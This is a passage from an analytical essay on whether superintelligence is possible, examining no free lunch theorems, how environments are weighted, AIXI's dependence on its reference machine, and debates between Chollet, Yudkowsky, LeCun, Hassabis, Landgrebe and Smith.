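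A small tournament shows how this can happen. Two players, P and Q, could each face the same two opponents. Each of the four possible games would be a win or a loss for P or Q, so there are 16 possible sets of results. A trainer can watch two games and must then name one of the players champion. The trainer succeeds if the champion would beat both opponents.

Suppose players P and Q each face the same two opponents, and a trainer who watches two of the four games tries to name a player who beats both opponents. One trainer watches P's two games, and names P if it wins both and Q otherwise. This works in 7 of the 16 possible combinations of results. Another trainer watches each player face the first opponent and names a winner, if there is one. This works in only 6. The first method is better even though all 16 combinations count equally. The original theorem doesn't apply, because success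 also depends on games that the trainer never watched.

The 2005 result is relevant to Hoel's argument because he calls evolution a game that lasts forever, and he might expect trade-offs to be strongest in competition between players. However, the result is about training methods that produce a champion. Species in the wild don't do that, so it isn't a counterexample to his claims about organisms.

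### The theorem as an argument against AI

*No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, complains that people often cite the theorem against general AI without looking at its assumptions. It argues that any such claim about real systems needs a limit on resources, such as memory or training time. A specialist can probably beat a generalist with the same resources, but we don't know by how much. A generalist with more resources can catch up, and on some tasks, such as arithmetic, the specialist soon reaches 100% accuracy and can't improve further.

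One commenter gives the example of a chess program with a table of good opening moves. Somebody had to work out that table, and a general program that knew the rules could do the same work and then play equally well. A program can't store such tables for every possible game, but it can prepare for the games it is going to play. This seems right to me for board games, provided the program has time to prepare.

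Another commenter suspects that Wolpert misunderstood his own theorem, because he never justified giving all problems equal weight. This is unfair, since the 1997 paper says that practical problems don't have equal weights.

AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductory articles on AI safety, argues more simply that a general AI has to work only in our universe and can perform badly in universes that don't exist. Wolpert would probably object that two universes could have produced the same observations so far and still differ tomorrow, so we can't prove which one we are in. But people have the same problem and still do science. AISafety.info's argument does need evidence that our universe has enough structure for a machine to exploit much better than we do, and the theorem provides no evidence for or against that.

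### What this means for the second premise

The theorem does support part of Hoel's argument. Under its assumptions, any algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on others, and this would also be true of a superintelligence. Every successful learner relies on assumptions about its environment and will do badly where they are false, so no mind does well in every possible environment.

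But Hoel's second premise is about conflicts between abilities that matter, such as playing Go and telling jokes. The theorem doesn't cover possible causes of these conflicts, like limited memory, so Hoel needs direct evidence about organisms and machines. He calls the difficulty of getting a neural network trained on one task to do well on another "implicit proof" of his principle. But a network that has learned Go may be unable to play poker only because it never learned poker. To show a trade-off, we would have to teach it poker and find that its Go got worse, and that more training or a larger network didn't fix the problem.

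## How the weighting of environments decides the answer

Suppose every environment is type A or type B. A generalist scores 0.8 in type A and 0.6 in type B, while a specialist scores 0.9 and 0.2. The weight given to each type determines which one has the higher average score.

| Weight on type A | Generalist's average | Specialist's average |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
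| 80% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.865 |

The specialist leads the generalist by 0.1 in type A environments and trails by 0.4 in type B, so the generalist has the higher average exactly when type A has less than 80% of the weight. The generalist never dominates the specialist, whatever the weights, because the specialist is always better in type A.

Suppose the specialist stands for people, and "superintelligence" means an agent whose average is at least 0.2 above ours. The generalist is a superintelligence if type A has 40% of the weight or less. At 60% it is only somewhat better than us, and at 95% it is worse, although neither its abilities nor ours have changed. So "is superintelligence possible?" has no answer until somebody says which environments count and how much. An agent that dominates us would be the exception, since its average could never be lower than ours, whatever the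 weighting.

### Choosing the weights

The no free lunch theorems show that equal weights, though they look neutral, make all methods perform equally well on average. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter's *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), the sky has been blue for a thousand years, yet equal weights on all possible sequences of colours make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

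"Equal" is also ambiguous. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) suggest treating all programs equally, instead of all the problems that programs can produce. If a computer runs a series of coin flips as a program, short programs turn up far more often than long ones, and so do the problems they produce. Treating programs equally therefore leads to something close to the universal prior, under which methods don't all perform equally well.

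A cautious designer might judge each agent by its lowest score instead of its average. The generalist then wins 0.6 to 0.2. But this standard is very sensitive to the list of environments. If we add the "hell" environment, which always gives a score of 0, every agent's lowest score is 0.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes a less pessimistic standard, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. For each environment, we measure how far each agent falls short of the best available score, and we prefer the agent whose largest shortfall is smallest. Hell no longer affects the comparison, because no agent can do better there. The generalist's largest shortfall is 0.1 and the specialist's is 0.4, so the generalist wins again.

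However, an agent that has to choose blindly can still fall far short. Suppose only one of 1,000 identical doors has a reward of 1 behind it. Every agent has some door that it picks with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. In the environment where the reward is behind that door, the agent's expected reward is at least 0.999 lower than that of an agent that always picks it. If the number of doors has no limit, every agent's shortfall gets arbitrarily close to 1 in some environment, so all agents tie again. Worst-case standards can therefore distinguish between agents only if someone first removes the hostile environments.

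A fourth approach is to estimate the weights by counting the tasks that come up. If 80 out of 100 sampled tasks are of type A, the true share could easily be from 72% to 88%, and that range is too wide to determine whether the generalist or the specialist is better. A sample of 10,000 would narrow it to about 79% to 81%.

More data doesn't help if some tasks never enter the records. The economists Dominitz and Manski, who have studied this problem in surveys, report that the main monthly household survey in the United States had a response rate of 67% in July 2025. Suppose we similarly have records of 67% of all tasks, and 90% of the recorded tasks are type A. The missing tasks could all be type B or all type A, so the true share of type A lies between 60% and 93%. Collecting more records with the same gap leaves this range just as wide. We could narrow it by assuming that the missing tasks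 resemble the recorded ones, but then the comparison would depend on that assumption.

| Weighting | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| All problems equal | All methods tie | What counts as one problem |
| Worst case | The generalist wins in the example; all agents tie if the list includes hostile environments | Which environments are on the list |
| Universal prior | Some agents do much better than others, and AIXI has the highest average | The reference machine |
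| Estimated from actual tasks | Some agents do better than others | The sample, and assumptions about missing tasks |

### Free lunches when simple problems count more

Under the universal prior, a learner can beat random guessing. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for problems where each item on a list is labeled 0 or 1, and the learner has to predict the last few labels after seeing all the others. Their proof uses a crude learner that predicts all 1s if every label it has seen is 1. Otherwise, it predicts the same label for every remaining item, choosing whichever of 0 and 1 is right at least half the time on average.

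On a long enough list, this learner's average error is below 50%. The weight of the rule "everything is 1" never falls below a fixed minimum, however long the list gets, because its program stays short. A rule that breaks this pattern only at the end gets less and less weight as the list grows. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak", since an error of 49.999% would satisfy it.

Their second learner does much better. It chooses the simplest rule that fits the labels it has seen and applies that rule to the rest. On a long list of which it has seen only a small share, its error rate is at most about

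2 × (length of the true rule in bits) / (number of labels seen)

If the learner sees 100,000 labels chosen at random from a million, and the true rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, the learner gets at most about 2% of the remaining labels wrong. If the labels themselves are random, the rule is as long as the list of labels, and the formula gives no useful limit on the number of errors.

The labels the learner sees also have to be a fair sample. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the 16 binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight labels sees eight 0s. The simplest rule that fits them is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A random selection of labels would probably include both 0s and 1s.

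No program can run this second learner in general, because finding the simplest rule requires computing Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that ordinary compression software might approximate it. They prove that one method can do well on every kind of structured problem, but they don't prove that a practical method can.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the universal prior also gives a free lunch for search, but that no computable search method does much better than random search. For one common measure of performance, they proved that this limit also holds for methods that no computer could run.

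Such a limit arises, for example, when a single prize is hidden in one of a million boxes. A program for one of these arrangements needs only the number of the box, which takes about 20 bits, plus a short fixed part. Each of the million arrangements therefore has a small weight, but together they keep a fixed share of the total, however many boxes there are. If this share is 1%, any search method needs at least 5,000 looks on average, because it averages about 500,000 looks in that 1% of cases. With a billion boxes, it needs at least 5 million. The average grows in proportion to the number of boxes, as it does for random search.

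But a method that needs 5,000 looks where random search needs up to 500,000 has a considerable advantage. It could even find a prize immediately in 99% of cases and still have a poor average, because the other 1% take so long. If we measured the chance of finding a prize within ten looks, the same method would rate as excellent. So the size of the free lunch depends on both how we measure performance and how we weight the problems.

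### Simplicity in real data

These results matter in practice only if real problems tend to be simple in the relevant sense. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) that they do, and that neural networks are biased toward the same kind of simplicity.

They tested the data for structure by compressing the labels. A trained network gives a probability to each possible label, and a standard coding method uses shorter codes for more likely labels. If the codes, the compressed network and the decoding program together take up less space than a plain list of the labels, the labels have some structure.

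Random labels almost never pass this test, because hardly any random list has a much shorter description. Goldblum and colleagues also proved a corresponding limit on learning. A network that compresses to 10,000 bits can almost certainly save only about 1% of the space needed for a million random yes-or-no labels, so its predictions are hardly better than guesses.

Real labels, unlike random ones, could usually be compressed. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Listing the labels of its 50,000 training images takes about 166,000 bits, and the networks compressed them to far fewer. The same method worked on most of the tables of data that the team tried. For the image collections, the team could say with extremely high confidence that the labels were not random.

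In another experiment, they trained networks designed for images on tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, treating each column as a pixel. These tables have no spatial structure. Even so, the networks compressed well enough to guarantee limits on their errors in new cases, and the guaranteed performance was most of what they actually achieved.

The team also studied number sequences, measuring each one's complexity by the length of its shortest formula in a small language they had devised. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was exponentially more likely to produce simple sequences than complex ones, and better versions had a stronger bias toward simplicity. Untrained language models with random settings were also more likely to produce simple sequences, so the bias can't come entirely from the training text.

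Goldblum and colleagues use these findings to dispute the common view that an expert has to pick a different learner for each problem. A single system could try many learners and choose between them by cross-validation. If future cases come from the same source as the test examples, a standard formula limits how far the test results can understate the true error rate. With 10,000 held-back examples and 1,000 candidates, we can be 95% confident that the winner's true error rate is at most 2.2 percentage points above its test error rate. With a million candidates, this margin rises only to 2.9 points.

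This is good evidence that one method can exploit structure in many kinds of data, which counts against the idea that every problem needs its own specialized method. However, people usually collect and publish data because they expect to find a pattern in it, so these data sets may be simpler than the problems a machine would meet elsewhere. We also can't infer from the results how far a machine could surpass people, who may already exploit most of the same structure.

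### Changing the reference machine

The weights in the universal prior depend on the reference machine. If running one machine's programs on another takes an extra 100 bits, switching to the second machine can reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

This does limited damage in pure prediction. A change of machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, because a predictor finds out the right answer whatever it guessed. But AIXI finds out only what happens after the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from ever trying the others. Leike and Hutter used this to design a reference machine on which AIXI imitates almost any program we choose, including one that does nothing:

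1. Start with the mixture of environments that AIXI would use on an ordinary reference machine.
2. Build a trap that gives the same observations and rewards as this mixture for as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, the trap pays 0 for ever.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives the trap 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture 1%. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior.
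4. While AIXI does nothing, the trap and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same events. AIXI's experience therefore never changes the balance between them.
5. If AIXI acts, it can expect a reward of at most 0.01, since it gets nothing in the trap and at most 1 in the other environments. If doing nothing promises more than 0.01, AIXI goes on doing nothing.

Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic" prior. It works just as well for a program that behaves terribly. In one of their examples, AIXI imitates a predictor that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. If they choose a program whose Legg–Hutter score is near the minimum and give the trap enough weight, they can bring AIXI's score as close to the minimum as they like.

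We can also keep AIXI the same and change the reference machine used for scoring. Take an environment that sends an agent to heaven if it does nothing on its first turn and to hell otherwise. If the reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight, an agent that never does anything scores at least 0.99. An ordinary AIXI scores at most 0.01 if it acts on its first turn. More generally, Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable agent there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

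There is even a universal prior under which all agents tie. Suppose an agent lives for 100 turns and chooses between two actions on each. The reference machine reads the first 100 bits of every program as a list of the turns on which to swap the two actions. All such lists have equal weight, so neither action is ever better on average. The universal prior was supposed to avoid the ties that equal weights produce, but on this machine it produces them too.

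These results prove that bad reference machines exist, but they don't show that ordinary programming languages are among them. Although Leike and Hutter consider the machines they built unnatural, nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to define one in 2010 by how easily machines can imitate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring that two machines can run each other's programs with little extra code doesn't help much, because a dogmatic machine of the kind described above needs only about 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The extra code in the other direction is also short if the program to be imitated is simple.

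The choice of machine matters most where a single mistake is fatal, and less if every environment under consideration allows recovery from mistakes, as in Hutter's ergodic Markov decision processes. Making AIXI explore more can cure its dogmatism, but then it has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

Hoel used the Legg–Hutter score to show that superintelligence is definable, so his definition is incomplete until someone specifies a reference machine. The answer to Kelly's question of whether humans are already close to the maximum also depends on the reference machine. If a computer could in principle reproduce a person's behaviour, there is a reference machine on which that person scores almost as high as AIXI, but on other machines the gap could be enormous.

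### Software and its interpreter

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the trouble with AIXI comes from a more general mistake, which is to judge how intelligent a program is on its own. He says this can't be done because a program does nothing until some hardware interprets it. He calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's theory that the mind is separate from the body and controls it through the pineal gland.

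A program might steer a car by sending 1 for left and 0 for right. If someone crosses the wires, the same program will steer into the obstacles it used to avoid. Performance therefore depends on the whole system, including the wiring, but this doesn't rule out a system that performs extremely well. Engineers can usually check the wiring, and a program that learns from feedback could discover that left and right had been swapped, provided the car didn't crash first.

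Bennett proposes an alternative theory in which the mind is part of the environment, and derives what he calls an objective upper bound on intelligence. In his theory, the best learner chooses the "weakest" rule that fits its examples, the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. He relies on earlier proofs that this rule is most likely to work on new tasks.

Bennett's proofs assume that all tasks are equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would mean that the environment prefers some goals to others. That is debatable, since some tasks can come up more often than others without anybody preferring them. Treating tasks as equally likely is still a choice of weights, so his bound is objective only for those who accept that choice. His assumption doesn't lead to the tie between algorithms in the no free lunch theorems, because he counts tasks differently, which shows that equal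 weights can mean different things.

He also says that his upper bound is unattainable in practice, because we can build only finite systems. A system could fall short of that bound and still be far ahead of humans. He adds that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than people have thought, but he gives no calculation to support this.

### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

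Dominitz and Manski object to the use of Occam's razor itself. They say that people mean very different things by "simplicity", and they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Particles combine into galaxies and people into nations, so the universe contains both simple and complex things. They also cite the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's recent defence of Occam's razor in machine learning, which justifies simple hypotheses as a means of learning without assuming that the truth is simple.

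This argument is not a proof. Its complaint about vagueness doesn't apply directly to Legg and Hutter, who define simplicity precisely relative to a reference machine. But they have to choose that machine, and Leike and Hutter's results show how much can depend on the choice. The observation about galaxies and nations is weaker, because short rules can produce very complex things.

Dominitz and Manski also criticize scientists for using simplicity to select one hypothesis when several fit the evidence. The universal prior keeps all of them, gives the more complex ones less weight, and drops a hypothesis only when the evidence contradicts it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that it combines Occam's razor with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations.

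Dominitz and Manski start from a list of the environments that could be the real one, instead of the universal prior. Almost everyone agrees that the first step is to reject any option that another one dominates. After that, there are several reasonable ways to choose and no single best one. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". Statisticians had accepted the point about dominance fifty years before Hoel's essay, and they kept looking for good rules.

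Dominitz and Manski think intelligence consists mainly in drawing up a realistic list of possibilities, one that includes all the real ones and leaves out those that our knowledge rules out. They admit that "realistic" is vague, so their proposal moves the difficulty from choosing the weights to choosing the list. Anyone who wanted to compare a machine's average with ours would still need weights.

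### When the weights shift

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that calling a system "generally intelligent" means nothing unless we specify the tasks, their weights, the measure of performance and the system's resources. Its basic theorem is easy to prove. If an agent does well at one task and badly at another, we can classify it as general by putting all the weight on the first task, or as not general by putting all the weight on the second.

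He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the weights can destroy generality. One of his conditions for general intelligence is breadth, which requires an agent to reach a certain score on, say, 95% of tasks by weight. If the agent fails any task, we can shift weight onto that task until the failures exceed 5%.

But his theorem requires the shift itself to be larger than 5%, so it doesn't prove what he claims. How much weight we have to move depends on how close the agent is to the limit. If its failures already have 4.9% of the weight, moving a little over 0.1% is enough. If they have no weight, we have to move more than 5%.

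His theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. He argues that an agent can't be robust if some disturbance makes its results much worse on any share of tasks, however small. But his definition allows a certain share of bad results. If that allowance is 5% and the disturbance affects 1% of tasks, the agent is still robust. The proof works only if the allowance is zero.

Majumdar also says that no finite test can settle whether an agent is general under all possible weights. This is plausible for borderline agents, since it is hard to distinguish a failure rate of 4.9% from one of 5.1% by testing. But his proof compares an agent's results under two sets of weights that can be easy to tell apart. If the tasks the agent fails have no weight in one set and 10% of the weight in the other, a sample of 100 tasks from the second will almost certainly include a failure.

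Another of his theorems is correct but supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. He shows that an agent's score on its worst task in a finite list equals the lowest average it can get under any weighting of those tasks. He concludes that general intelligence can't be independent of the weights. But the generalist in the example at the start never averages less than 0.6, however we weight types A and B. An agent that does reasonably well on every task in a fixed list does reasonably well under any weighting, and this may be closer to what people mean by "general" than any particular average.

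Finally, Majumdar uses Henry Rice's 1951 theorem, which is related to the halting problem, to argue that no program can correctly decide for every agent whether it is general, so a machine can't verify its own general intelligence. But the theorem covers programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have limited time and memory. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, a tester could in principle run the agent on each task. Even where no method works for every agent, a proof might still be available for a particular one.

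Majumdar calls predictions of when general intelligence will arrive "category errors" because they leave out the weights. This is fair criticism of a vague prediction, but a forecaster can answer it by naming the tasks and the required scores. The forecaster also doesn't need exact weights if the margin is large. If type A has about 50% of the weight, that share would have to rise by 30 percentage points before the generalist lost its lead over the specialist. At 79%, a rise of two points would put the generalist behind.

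## Which environments the real world contains

Comparing machines with people requires at least a rough idea of which environments they will meet. Writers on the limits of AI disagree about what those environments are like. Some think the world is orderly enough for one method to learn much of it. Others think every mind fits only a small part of the world, or that it changes too much for a machine to learn it at all.

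### An orderly universe

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that machines could not rapidly design smarter and smarter machines. One of his reasons was that general intelligence doesn't exist. He cited the no free lunch theorem, and said that an octopus's intelligence is specialized for being an octopus, just as ours is specialized for being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive for long in an octopus's body, because it is built for hands, a mouth that can suck, and eyes on a moving head. He also pointed out that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence.

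Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now works on the risks of advanced AI, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main example is that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. Evolution didn't prepare us for the Moon, but the Moon has a lot in common with the Earth. For instance, electrons have the same charge there, and past experience is still a guide to the future. We would be helpless in a universe where the future had nothing to do with the past, but we don't live in one.

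Yudkowsky uses a coin of unknown bias to show how a method can be general without being universal. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flip a (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) probability of heads. This probability starts at 50% and reaches 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The table compares Laplace's rule with a rule that always assigns heads 50% and a specialist rule that always assigns it 73%. Better predictions allow a shorter record of the flips, so the table shows how many bits each rule needs on average to record 1,000 flips.

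| Coin | Always 50% | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,004 |
| 73% heads | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| 7% heads | 1,000 | 1,789 | 371 |

The specialist beats Laplace's rule by 5 bits on its own coin and loses by more than 1,400 bits on the third coin. On a fair coin, Laplace's rule does only 4 bits worse than ignoring the evidence. Yudkowsky grants that learning from evidence may carry such a penalty but considers it fairly small.

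Laplace's rule counts heads and tails but ignores their order. If a coin strictly alternates, the rule needs about 1,005 bits to encode the sequence, while a person soon spots the pattern. Solomonoff's method, which weighs all programs, would find any pattern that a short enough program can generate. Yudkowsky therefore ranks them from least to most general as the specialist, Laplace's rule, people and Solomonoff's method. The specialist beats Laplace's rule on some coins, but Laplace's rule does much better across the kinds of coins that an orderly universe is likely to contain.

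This is a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem. Chollet is right that every mind relies on assumptions, but the assumption that the future resembles the past in some simple way holds in a huge number of environments. The example also gives a reason to think something could be more general than we are.

It doesn't show how much more general a machine could be. No program can run Solomonoff's method, so we don't know how much of the gap between people and that ideal a real machine could close. A wrong guess about a mushroom can also be fatal, while one about a coin does little harm. And although the laws of nature are shared, someone who knows all of physics still doesn't know which mushrooms are poisonous or what the local word for water is. A general learner has to find these things out separately in each place, and may not have time.

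The Moon example has a similar limit. Astronauts survived there by bringing air, in suits that other people had designed. Chollet could say that a civilization rather than a brain reached the Moon. Yudkowsky thinks it makes little difference whether we count a hundred agents or one, as long as they pursue a goal coherently. But it changes the standard a superintelligence has to meet, because outdoing one person is much easier than outdoing everyone who worked on the Moon landings.

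Yudkowsky's octopus example is more useful for Hoel's argument. He says the part of our brain that controls movement could be like the rule that always gives 73%, in which case it would never adapt to eight arms. Or it could be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 73% but can learn. If the coin actually lands heads 7% of the time, the estimate from Laplace's rule will fall to about 13% after 1,000 flips and below 8% after 10,000. Both brains would do badly in an octopus at first, but only the first would be permanently handicapped. Hoel's principle, that adapting to one set of conditions is a handicap in others, doesn't distinguish between these cases. Yudkowsky says we can only find out from evidence which case applies to our brains, and adds that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars.

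He also mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and, by playing against itself for three days, learned to play far better than any human. He takes this to show that a machine can do without the culture that people need. The result is strong evidence for Go, where a program can practise against an exact copy of the environment, but no one has such a copy of most of the world.

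### General in principle and in practice

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a similar argument between two AI researchers in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense. People use it to mean human-level intelligence, he said, but human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which he thinks we play badly because our brains have too little memory to search through many lines of play.

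Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning. But he said the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He had in mind a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and he thinks brains and today's large AI models approximate one.

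A person with unlimited paper, time and patience could carry out any program by hand, even one that plays perfect chess. But nobody has unlimited time, so we can infer almost nothing about what an agent can do in a lifetime from its ability to run any program. A home computer from the 1970s could also run any program if it had unlimited memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent, so this ability doesn't distinguish brains from much simpler things either.

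Running a program is also easier than finding it. For every computable predictor there is a computable sequence it never learns (the diagonal construction), so no single machine can learn everything computable, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Hassabis's claim is true only in the weaker sense that every computable task has a program that a brain or computer could run if somebody supplied it.

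LeCun's position has its own weakness. A paper he co-wrote claims that the human brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A simple count shows that this must be true. A grid of 20 by 20 squares, each black or white, has about 10^120 possible pictures. A rule that sorts them into two groups must put each picture in one group or the other, so there are about 2^(10^120) possible rules. If a brain has 10^15 connections and each stores 32 bits, it can be in at most about 2^(3 × 10^16) states, so it can follow only a tiny fraction of the rules.

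But even a computer that stored one bit on every atom in the observable universe (about 10^80) could follow only a tiny fraction of these rules. Every possible machine is "specialized" by this count, so we can't use it to judge whether a machine could be far more capable than we are. Nearly all of the rules are also patternless lists of answers that nobody has any use for, as with the problems in the no free lunch theorems.

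Hassabis has a better argument, based on what people have done with limited resources. He says it is amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. This is evidence that a brain can do well in environments very unlike the ones that shaped it. But it may overstate how general we are, because people invent games and machines that suit human abilities, and we may never notice the problems that are beyond us. LeCun and his co-authors similarly say that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

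The two men disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Both think finite systems have to specialize, and both know that machines beat us at chess. LeCun's view makes superhuman machines easier to imagine, because if a lack of memory holds us back, more memory is an obvious way for a machine to surpass us. His view also weakens Kelly's suggestion that we might already be near the maximum, at least for tasks like chess. LeCun does think it delusional to expect human-level AI within a year or two, and he doubts that language models alone can reach it, but those are claims about timing and methods.

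### Environments that keep changing

Yudkowsky, LeCun and Hassabis all assume that the past gives a learner useful information. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think it doesn't give a machine enough. In their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argued that human-level general AI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend this claim against its critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, relying mainly on the idea of ergodicity.

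A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. A gamble from the physicist Ole Peters is an example of a non-ergodic process. In each round, a coin flip multiplies all of a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of these numbers is 1.05, so the gamble seems to offer a gain of 5% per round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount, which is a loss of about 5% per round.

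Suppose many players each start with $100. After two rounds, a quarter of them have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, although three out of four players have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, but the typical player has 52 cents and only about 14% of players are ahead. A few very lucky players account for the high average, so we can learn very little about it from one player's results.

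But non-ergodic processes are not always hard to learn. Anyone who watches this gamble for a while can work out the odds and see that it is a mistake to risk everything. A player who bets only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies the total by 1.125 or 0.9, so the typical player has about $186 after 100 rounds. Or suppose a factory makes equal numbers of coins that land heads 73% and 7% of the time, and each person gets one coin for life. Across all the coins, 40% of flips are heads, but each person's share of heads settles at either 73% or 7%. The process is therefore non-ergodic, yet a person using Laplace's rule soon learns which coin they have.

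Landgrebe and Smith themselves say the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems. Their stronger argument is that the rules of such systems keep changing. *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) contrasts complex systems with "logic systems" such as steam engines, whose behaviour a fixed list of variables can describe. A child learns to walk, then to swim and play tag, and each skill adds new ways for the child's behaviour to vary. Patterns appear in a school playground, but they can change at any moment for countless reasons. A model that uses the old variables can't represent the new ones, and no sample of past behaviour is representative of what comes next.

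They correctly conclude that the usual guarantees of machine learning don't apply here. A model that makes few errors on its training data is guaranteed a high probability of few errors later only if the later data come from the same distribution. But a system can work well without that guarantee. There are also guarantees that assume no distribution, such as the regret bound for Hedge, the algorithm that follows weighted experts, though that bound wouldn't help much if every expert used outdated variables.

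The argument also requires that new situations have too little in common with old ones for knowledge to carry over. A new playground game surprises an observer, but it still consists of children running, hiding and arguing about the rules. This is Yudkowsky's point about the Moon on a smaller scale. How much carries over probably varies widely between environments, and it can't be inferred from non-ergodicity alone.

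In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines couldn't learn to hold real conversations from recorded ones, because the recordings are never representative, and that any such machine would soon fail in a way that no human would. They thought machines couldn't match even the intelligence of a bee. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year, and huge numbers of people now have long conversations with systems like it. These systems do sometimes fail in strange ways, but their success is hard to reconcile with the claim that the training data could never be adequate.

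Landgrebe and Smith now respond that tests exaggerate what AI can do. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce solutions that they must have seen in training. Leading models scored above 70% on that test, but when SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that isn't public, came out in 2025, they scored only about 23% on it. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the newer test is also harder, and that flawed tests don't prove their thesis. They predict that machines will fail once tests consist of fresh material, because they think a model can't handle text unlike anything in its training data. This prediction suggests that the models should have solved almost none of the problems based on private code, but by Landgrebe and Smith's own account the models solved nearly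 a quarter of them.

### Whether people are an exception

People live in the same changing environments, so an argument of this kind has to explain how we manage it. William Rapaport raises this problem in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply to Landgrebe and Smith's book. He points out that saying we "cannot" model complex systems mathematically could mean that we know of no method for doing so, or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second and compare it with the halting problem. But Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, whereas they offer only a survey of existing methods and the opinions of famous physicists that no others will be found. Rapaport concludes that they have shown a practical impossibility at most.

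Landgrebe and Smith come close to agreeing. They say we can never obtain a complex system's equations and starting conditions, but they don't claim that its behaviour would be uncomputable if we had them. For a brain, we would need the state of roughly 10^26 particles, as well as everything the brain interacts with. Their barrier is therefore practical, though it comes from a lack of knowledge rather than computing time. They still conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence, which is much stronger than their premises allow.

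Rapaport also thinks we don't need such a detailed model. AI researchers want a machine that can do what people do, and most don't care whether it does it the same way. Human abilities vary, so the machine only has to fall within the human range. Everyone who thinks or acts uses a simplified model of the world. The pilot of a hot-air balloon, for example, would gain nothing from knowing where every atom of the gas is. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport points out that people don't drive that well either. A car that had fewer serious accidents than we do would be an improvement.

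Landgrebe and Smith treat people as an exception. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. As materialists, they think the brain does this by physical means alone. Then either the brain uses a partial model that is good enough, in which case a machine might too, or it copes without a model, in which case the lack of one is no obstacle.

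Their best reply is probably that a brain is itself a complex system, while every computer program is a logic system with fixed variables, and perhaps only a complex system can keep up with other complex systems. Weather forecasting seems to be a counterexample, because the weather is one of their own examples of a complex system, and computers predict it several days ahead much better than people can by looking at the sky. People also probably don't respond without preparation. Evolution prepared our brains over hundreds of millions of years, and then we spend a long childhood learning from others. Chollet's example of children who grow up without human culture suggests how much we depend on this.

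Unpredictability limits what a superintelligence could do. If the weather on a particular day next year can't be forecast, a superintelligence can't forecast it better than we can. Environments like this lower the best possible score and so reduce the lead any machine could have over people. How often this matters is unclear, because an agent can often react to events instead of predicting them, as a cyclist does when correcting for gusts of wind.

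### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Unlike the weather, which is merely unpredictable, an opponent can study a system and lead it into the situations it handles worst, so the system's weaknesses determine which environments it meets. Researchers have tried this on programs that play Go far better than any human.

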